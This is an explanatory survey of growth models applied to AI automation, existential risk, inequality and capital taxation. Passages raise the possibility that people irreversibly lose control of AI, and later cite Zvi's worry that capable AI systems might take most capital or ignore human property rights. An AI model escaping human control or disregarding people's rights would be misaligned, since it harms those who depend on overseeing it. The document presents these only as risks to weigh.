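The planner in the model also responds optimally to danger, even if it is impatient. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety instead improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of technology. The hazard is A(t)/(1 + t)², where technology A(t) grows as (1 + t)^k. Total risk is finite if k is below 1 and infinite otherwise. Speeding up technology from k = 0.5 to k = 1.5 therefore turns possible survival into certain catastrophe, because safety no longer improves fast enough to offset the danger from new technology.

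Competition could have a similar effect. In a 2019 online discussion of the paper's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one objection was that countries may build dangerous weapons however rich they are, because they fear being conquered. Wealth makes their citizens more willing to pay for safety, but no country can secure it alone. Similarly, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

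The model's timing is another weakness. The hazard takes over 170 years to halve at its long-run rate of decline. If the main danger comes from AI within a few years, there may be no time for rising incomes to change safety policy. Growth fast enough to make people much richer in those years would have to come from the AI.

### What the model implies for AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that even people who care only about reducing existential risk should often welcome technological progress. They favour safety measures that target particular dangers and do little to slow progress in general, but they do not say whether AI development should speed up or pause. They stress that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since progress lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They say specifically that their paper does not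 support the investor Marc Andreessen's opposition to heavy AI regulation.

Their main result also concerns progress in every field at once. Advancing AI ahead of the methods for controlling it is a different policy and may well be more dangerous. Ord notes that if advancing all progress would be harmful but advancing some parts of it would help, then advancing only the remaining parts would be worse than advancing everything.

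*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between state and transition risk to an AI laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, stronger AI and safety research. If the laboratory stops improving its AI and gives all its computing power to customers, it avoids transition risk for a while, but state risk continues and nobody learns how to make the next model safer. If it does safety research during the delay, what it learns protects every later model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner has no such reason to wait, because giving up consumption reduces risk immediately but adds no knowledge that could be used later.

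*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also differs from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model in assuming that danger ends once AI surpasses human experts. Additional safety research therefore becomes less beneficial as that point approaches, whereas in their model growth keeps making safety more valuable relative to consumption.

Gan's numerical scenario starts from a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI during eighteen months of full-speed development. That figure is a judgement by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The risk falls to 8% if the laboratory first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then resumes development, delaying no milestone by more than twelve months. This holds even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work.

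With the values from the earlier example, the delay loses at most 0.5 years of bliss. If losing control is as bad as extinction, the reduction in risk is worth 670 years of bliss at ρ = 0 and 32 at ρ = 2%. At ρ = 2%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a little over one percentage point. The choice of ρ would affect whether to delay only if the delay lowered the risk by less than that, so for a risk this large, the productivity of safety research matters much more than ρ.

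## Who owns the capital when households differ in patience

A planner applies one value of ρ to everyone, but real households differ in patience. At the end of his 1928 paper, Ramsey considered families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. He predicted that society would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

The prediction follows from the Ramsey formula. A family's consumption rises while the interest rate is above its ρ and falls while the rate is below it, so consumption can stop changing only at the two extremes. Patient families stop saving once they reach bliss, while impatient ones borrow until interest payments leave them barely enough to survive. Suppose bliss requires £5,000 a year, as in Ramsey's table, and survival requires £100. If ten families in a hundred are patient enough to reach bliss,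 they receive £50,000 of the community's £59,000, or 85%.

### Becker's proof

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, studied a model in which households differ in patience, earn wages and cannot borrow. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

In a steady state, the interest rate r must equal the lowest ρ. If r were higher, the most patient household would keep saving and its consumption would keep growing, so the economy would not be in a steady state. If r were lower, every household would run down its capital until none was left. But the first machines in an economy without capital earn an enormous return, so r could not be that low. When r equals the lowest ρ, it is too low to make saving worthwhile for the less patient households, so they own no capital.

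This describes a resting point, and economists later found that the economy does not always settle there when people make decisions period by period.

Wages keep the inequality in Becker's steady state moderate. Suppose the most patient tenth of households have a ρ of 2%, capital earns a third of output, 5% of capital wears out each year and technology is constant. The patient households own all the capital, yet each consumes only about 2.4 times as much as any other household, because two thirds of output goes to wages. If automation raised capital's share of output to 90%, the ratio would rise to about 27.

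### How fast the patient pull ahead

When two households earn the same return and share the same θ, their consumption grows at (r − ρ₁)/θ and (r − ρ₂)/θ. The ratio between them therefore grows at

**(ρ₂ − ρ₁)/θ.**

If two households' discount rates ρ differ by one percentage point and θ = 2, the ratio of the more patient household's consumption to the other's grows by 0.5% a year and doubles in about 139 years. The interest rate does not affect this gap in growth. At r = 5%, households with a ρ of 1% and 2% raise their consumption by 2% and 1.5% a year. At r = 25%, they raise it by 12% and 11.5%.

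In an AK economy without wages, each household's wealth grows as fast as its consumption. If the patient households start with a tenth of all capital, patience alone takes about 440 years to raise their share to half, even in an economy that doubles every six years. The less patient households own a shrinking share, but they still get richer, rather than declining toward subsistence like Ramsey's improvident families, because the return on capital stays far above everyone's ρ.

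Fast growth also changes which households' wealth grows fastest. In *On Ramsey's conjecture with AK technology*, Nakamura (2014) let households differ in θ as well as ρ and found that the most patient household does not always end up with all the capital. The table compares the growth of two households' wealth.

| Return on capital | ρ = 1%, θ = 2 | ρ = 4%, θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.7% |
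| 13% | 6% | 6% |
| 25% | 12% | 14% |

At ordinary returns, the patient household's wealth grows faster than the impatient household's. When returns exceed 13%, the impatient household's wealth grows faster, because its lower θ makes it more willing to consume less now in exchange for much more later. With returns as high as full automation might bring, a small difference in θ can matter more than a difference of several percentage points in the discount rate ρ.

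### Unequal returns

Households may also earn different returns, and a one-point gap in r has the same effect as a one-point gap in ρ. But gaps in r can become much larger. Suppose rich investors earn returns a tenth higher than others do. When the others earn 5%, the gap is half a point, and at θ = 2 the ratio of rich to ordinary wealth doubles in 277 years. When the others earn 25%, the gap is 2.5 points and the ratio doubles in 55 years.

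In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect such gaps to last. They revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because when capital needs workers, accumulating more of it lowers the return and raises wages, which limits inequality. As evidence, they cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Once machines can do all the work, accumulating capital no longer limits inequality in this way.

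Who owns capital at that moment would matter enormously. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and the richest 1% own 54% of American households' public shares. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half, and Trammell and Patel expect it to gain little from automation. They note that the median American house costs as much as 400 acres of Montana pasture, which could be used for robot factories.

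The Gini coefficient for income is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. It is now 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. With full automation, by one estimate, it might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

If some households earn higher returns than others, wealth inequality would keep rising. Privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small investors can rarely buy into them. Trammell and Patel add that poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to import equipment for their underused workers. Countries' incomes would stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with.

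Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up owning the capital. An investment that gains 80% or loses 50% each year with equal probability returns 15% on average, but someone who invests everything in it typically loses about 5% a year, because a gain and a loss together leave 90% of the original sum. Someone who invests 37.5% of their wealth in it each year and keeps the rest in cash typically gains 2.8% a year, the most that any split between the two can achieve. Economists call choosing the share with the highest typical growth the Kelly rule. Trammell and Patel point out that, among people who save at the same rate and have the same opportunities, those who roughly follow this rule eventually own nearly everything. They expect the long-run winners to be people who start rich, save patiently, invest close to the Kelly rule and can bind their heirs to do the same.

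### Replies to Trammell and Patel

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share may rise a long way but doubts that labour's share will fall to zero. A fall to zero would require machines to replace people perfectly in everything, or capital to grow for ever, which is possible only if its return stays above what savers require, however much capital there is. Albrecht argues that fast progress makes this harder because it makes machines obsolete. If machines lose 30% of their value a year and savers require a 3% return, they have to produce more than 33% of their cost every year.

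But machines become obsolete because newer ones are better value. If old machines lose 25% of their value a year for this reason, a dollar spent next year buys a third more output than a dollar spent now. If today's machines produce 30% of their cost, next year's would produce 40%, which clears Albrecht's hurdle. Obsolescence therefore can't stop accumulation for long while progress continues and people still value the extra output. Diminishing returns from land or energy are a stronger reason to expect capital to stop growing.

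Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive global tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances. Albrecht replies that savers will stop investing until their after-tax return is back to its earlier level, and that the smaller capital stock will lower wages.

In the calibrated Cass–Koopmans economy, where savers require a 5% return, a 20% tax on the net return eventually reduces the capital stock by 16% and wages by 6%. If the government pays all the revenue to workers, however, their total income is only about 0.5% lower than without the tax. Albrecht's objection is therefore strong only if the government spends the revenue on something else. Once wages have vanished, people without capital lose nothing from the tax. It still slows growth in an AK economy, but it gives them an income they would otherwise not have.

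Collecting the tax could be difficult. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax rate, so the investor puts all new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after around a decade at a 5% return, and in less than a year at a 100% return. Taxes on land avoid this problem, but cannot raise more than land earns.

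A flat tax on consumption avoids the loss of growth, and would guarantee everyone a minimum level of consumption if the government paid out the revenue equally. But Trammell and Patel point out that ownership would still become ever more concentrated. The choice between the two taxes depends partly on whether concentrated ownership is harmful, for instance because it brings political power.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi cares more about how much the poorest can consume than about the gap between rich and poor. After forty years of growth at 11.5% a year, output is a hundred times larger, so 1% of it would equal everything the economy produces today. Zvi's main objection to the essay is that it takes for granted that people will still own the capital. If AI systems are allowed to own property, they would probably invest better than humans and end up with most of it, and if they are not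 allowed to, nothing guarantees that they will respect human property rights. Zvi quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd to imagine such capable AI still obeying the property law of 2025. The Ramsey model cannot be used to answer this objection, because it assumes that owners keep what they save.

### Saving to win a share of AI

If ownership at the moment of automation matters so much, people have a reason to accumulate wealth beforehand. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Caleb Maresca assumes that AI replaces all workers on an uncertain date and that each household then gets a share of the AI labour proportional to its capital raised to the power λ. At λ = 0 every household gets the same amount, at λ = 1 a household with twice the capital gets twice as much, and at λ = 2 it gets four times as much.

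Households have a strong incentive to save because their share of AI labour would last for ever. Maresca uses logarithmic utility and discounts the future at only about 1% a year, so an average share is worth nearly a hundred years of present consumption. Suppose the chance that AI arrives next year is 1% and λ = 1. A household that increases its capital by a tenth gives up about one year's consumption. If AI arrives, it would get a tenth more AI labour, worth nearly ten years' consumption. Even at a 1% chance, that adds about ten percentage points to the return on saving.

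Bonds don't count towards the share, so lenders demand a higher interest rate to make up for the capital they could have owned instead. The table shows one-year interest rates under two forecasts of when AI will arrive, one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus that puts more weight on the next few years.

| λ | Cotra | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% |
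| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% |

Households in the model initially save about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. Because the households are identical, they save the same amount and none becomes richer than the others. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, since everyone would be better off if all agreed to save less.

The saving is wasteful partly because of how the model represents AI. AI raises productivity growth to 30% a year, but the total amount of labour stays fixed, so one household can gain AI labour only at another's expense. If people could build more AI by investing in chips and data centres, as in GATE, their saving would increase the total and might make AI arrive sooner. Households would also have less reason to rush, since those who missed the date could still buy machines afterwards. Maresca leaves this version to later research. The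 race better describes competition for things nobody can reproduce, such as political influence or a stake in one of a few leading AI companies.

### When owners can finance automation alone

Workers' savings help pay for machines, but automation may eventually make those savings unnecessary. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from capital and AI-labour income cover all the investment needed to maintain automation and extend it to new tasks. They assume a fixed saving rate for each kind of income instead of deriving it from households' patience.

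Suppose output is 100, of which capital earns 35, AI labour 15 and workers 50. Owners receive the income from capital and AI labour and save 40% of it, while workers save 5% of theirs. Continued automation requires investment of 22. Owners save only 20, so they need part of the 2.5 that workers save. Now suppose machines take over more tasks, so that AI labour earns 25 and output falls to 98. If capital still earns 35% of output, owners save 23.7 and no longer need the workers' savings. Breakaway can therefore happen even when the latest round of automation lowers output, because the automation moves income to people who save more of it. In the standard Ramsey model, a household would have no reason to save more just because its income came from machines instead of wages.

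Breakaway does not by itself impoverish workers. Edhan and Hellman find that additional AI labour raises total wages if it replaces human labour imperfectly enough. When physical capital earns a third of output, this requires an elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour below 3. Many jobs could also survive for a long time, since a job disappears only when machines can do all of its essential tasks. If machines can do 90% of all tasks, and a typical job consists of ten independent tasks, 65% of jobs still need a person.

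### Households that do not last for ever

The results so far assume families that never die out or change their habits. Within one lifetime, differences in patience matter little. After sixty years, a one-percentage-point gap in ρ produces a consumption gap of only 35% at θ = 2, and if nobody leaves a bequest, the next generation starts again from zero. Ramsey also considered this case, in which patient people lend when young and impatient people borrow, but no class ends up owning all the capital.

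Starting life without capital is harmless only while the young can earn wages. Benzell and colleagues model how automation can reduce those wages when software becomes longer-lasting. At first, the change raises demand for programmers, whose higher wages lead to more saving and more capital. Later, the stock of old software grows so large that firms need few new programmers, so wages fall and the young save less. The capital stock may then shrink so much that later generations are poorer than if the technology had never improved.

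Benzell and colleagues point out that this decline could not happen with a single household that lived forever, because scarcer capital would earn a higher return and the household would save more. In their model, people leave nothing to their children, and logarithmic utility makes the young save a fixed share of their income whatever the interest rate. Taxing the old to support the young could prevent the decline.

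In *Uneven Growth* (2022), Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo model households that save by the Ramsey formula, but each fortune has some chance of breaking up every year. In the Cass–Koopmans model, people respond to automation by saving until the return on capital falls back to ρ + θg, so the gains eventually go to workers. When fortunes keep breaking up, saving does not bring the return all the way back down, so automation can raise returns permanently, leave wages stagnant and increase wealth inequality.

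Suppose 4% of fortunes break up each year and the survivors grow one percentage point faster than the economy. One fortune in 10,000 then reaches ten times its starting size relative to the economy. If automation raises the return by two percentage points while the economy's growth stays the same, then with θ = 2 the survivors grow two points faster than the economy, and one fortune in 100 reaches that size. The result also weakens Albrecht's case against taxing capital, which assumes that savers always restore their old return.

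The arrival of people without wealth can have a similar effect to the breaking up of fortunes. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin let such people keep entering the economy and find that less patient households may keep some capital. But the newcomers must earn wages before they can save, so their arrival offers less patient households little protection once machines do all the work.

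### Patient philanthropists

A charitable foundation can outlast its founder and may be more patient than the public. In earlier work on philanthropy, Trammell argued that patient donors should often invest their money and leave today's giving to impatient donors.

A donor who waits a year has r more to give, but the recipients are richer by then, so each dollar does θg less good. The net gain is r − θg, which equals the public's ρ by the Ramsey formula. If that is 2%, a donor with a ρ of zero does 7.4 times as much good by waiting a century. The gain is the same whether the return is 5% and growth 1.5%, or the return is 25% and growth 11.5%.

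By this reasoning, a small donor should keep waiting, as in Koopmans's postponed splurge, until the fund is large enough that spending it makes the recipients noticeably richer. But the risk of losing the money is a reason to give sooner. If each year there is a 3% chance that a government seizes the fund or later trustees misuse it, waiting loses value and the donor should give now. The case for patience therefore depends heavily on property rights holding, which Zvi doubts.

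American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets a year. When the return is 5%, this rule stops a foundation from growing, so a patient donor has reason to want it relaxed. With full automation, the same rule would hardly restrain anyone. In the AK economy, a foundation that earned 25% and spent 5% would grow at 20% a year, and its share of all wealth would double about every eight years. The minimum would have to be 13.5% to keep that share from growing. Trammell and Patel therefore consider the current minimum close to meaningless unless governments raise it, and suggest that a similar minimum for individuals could limit inequality.
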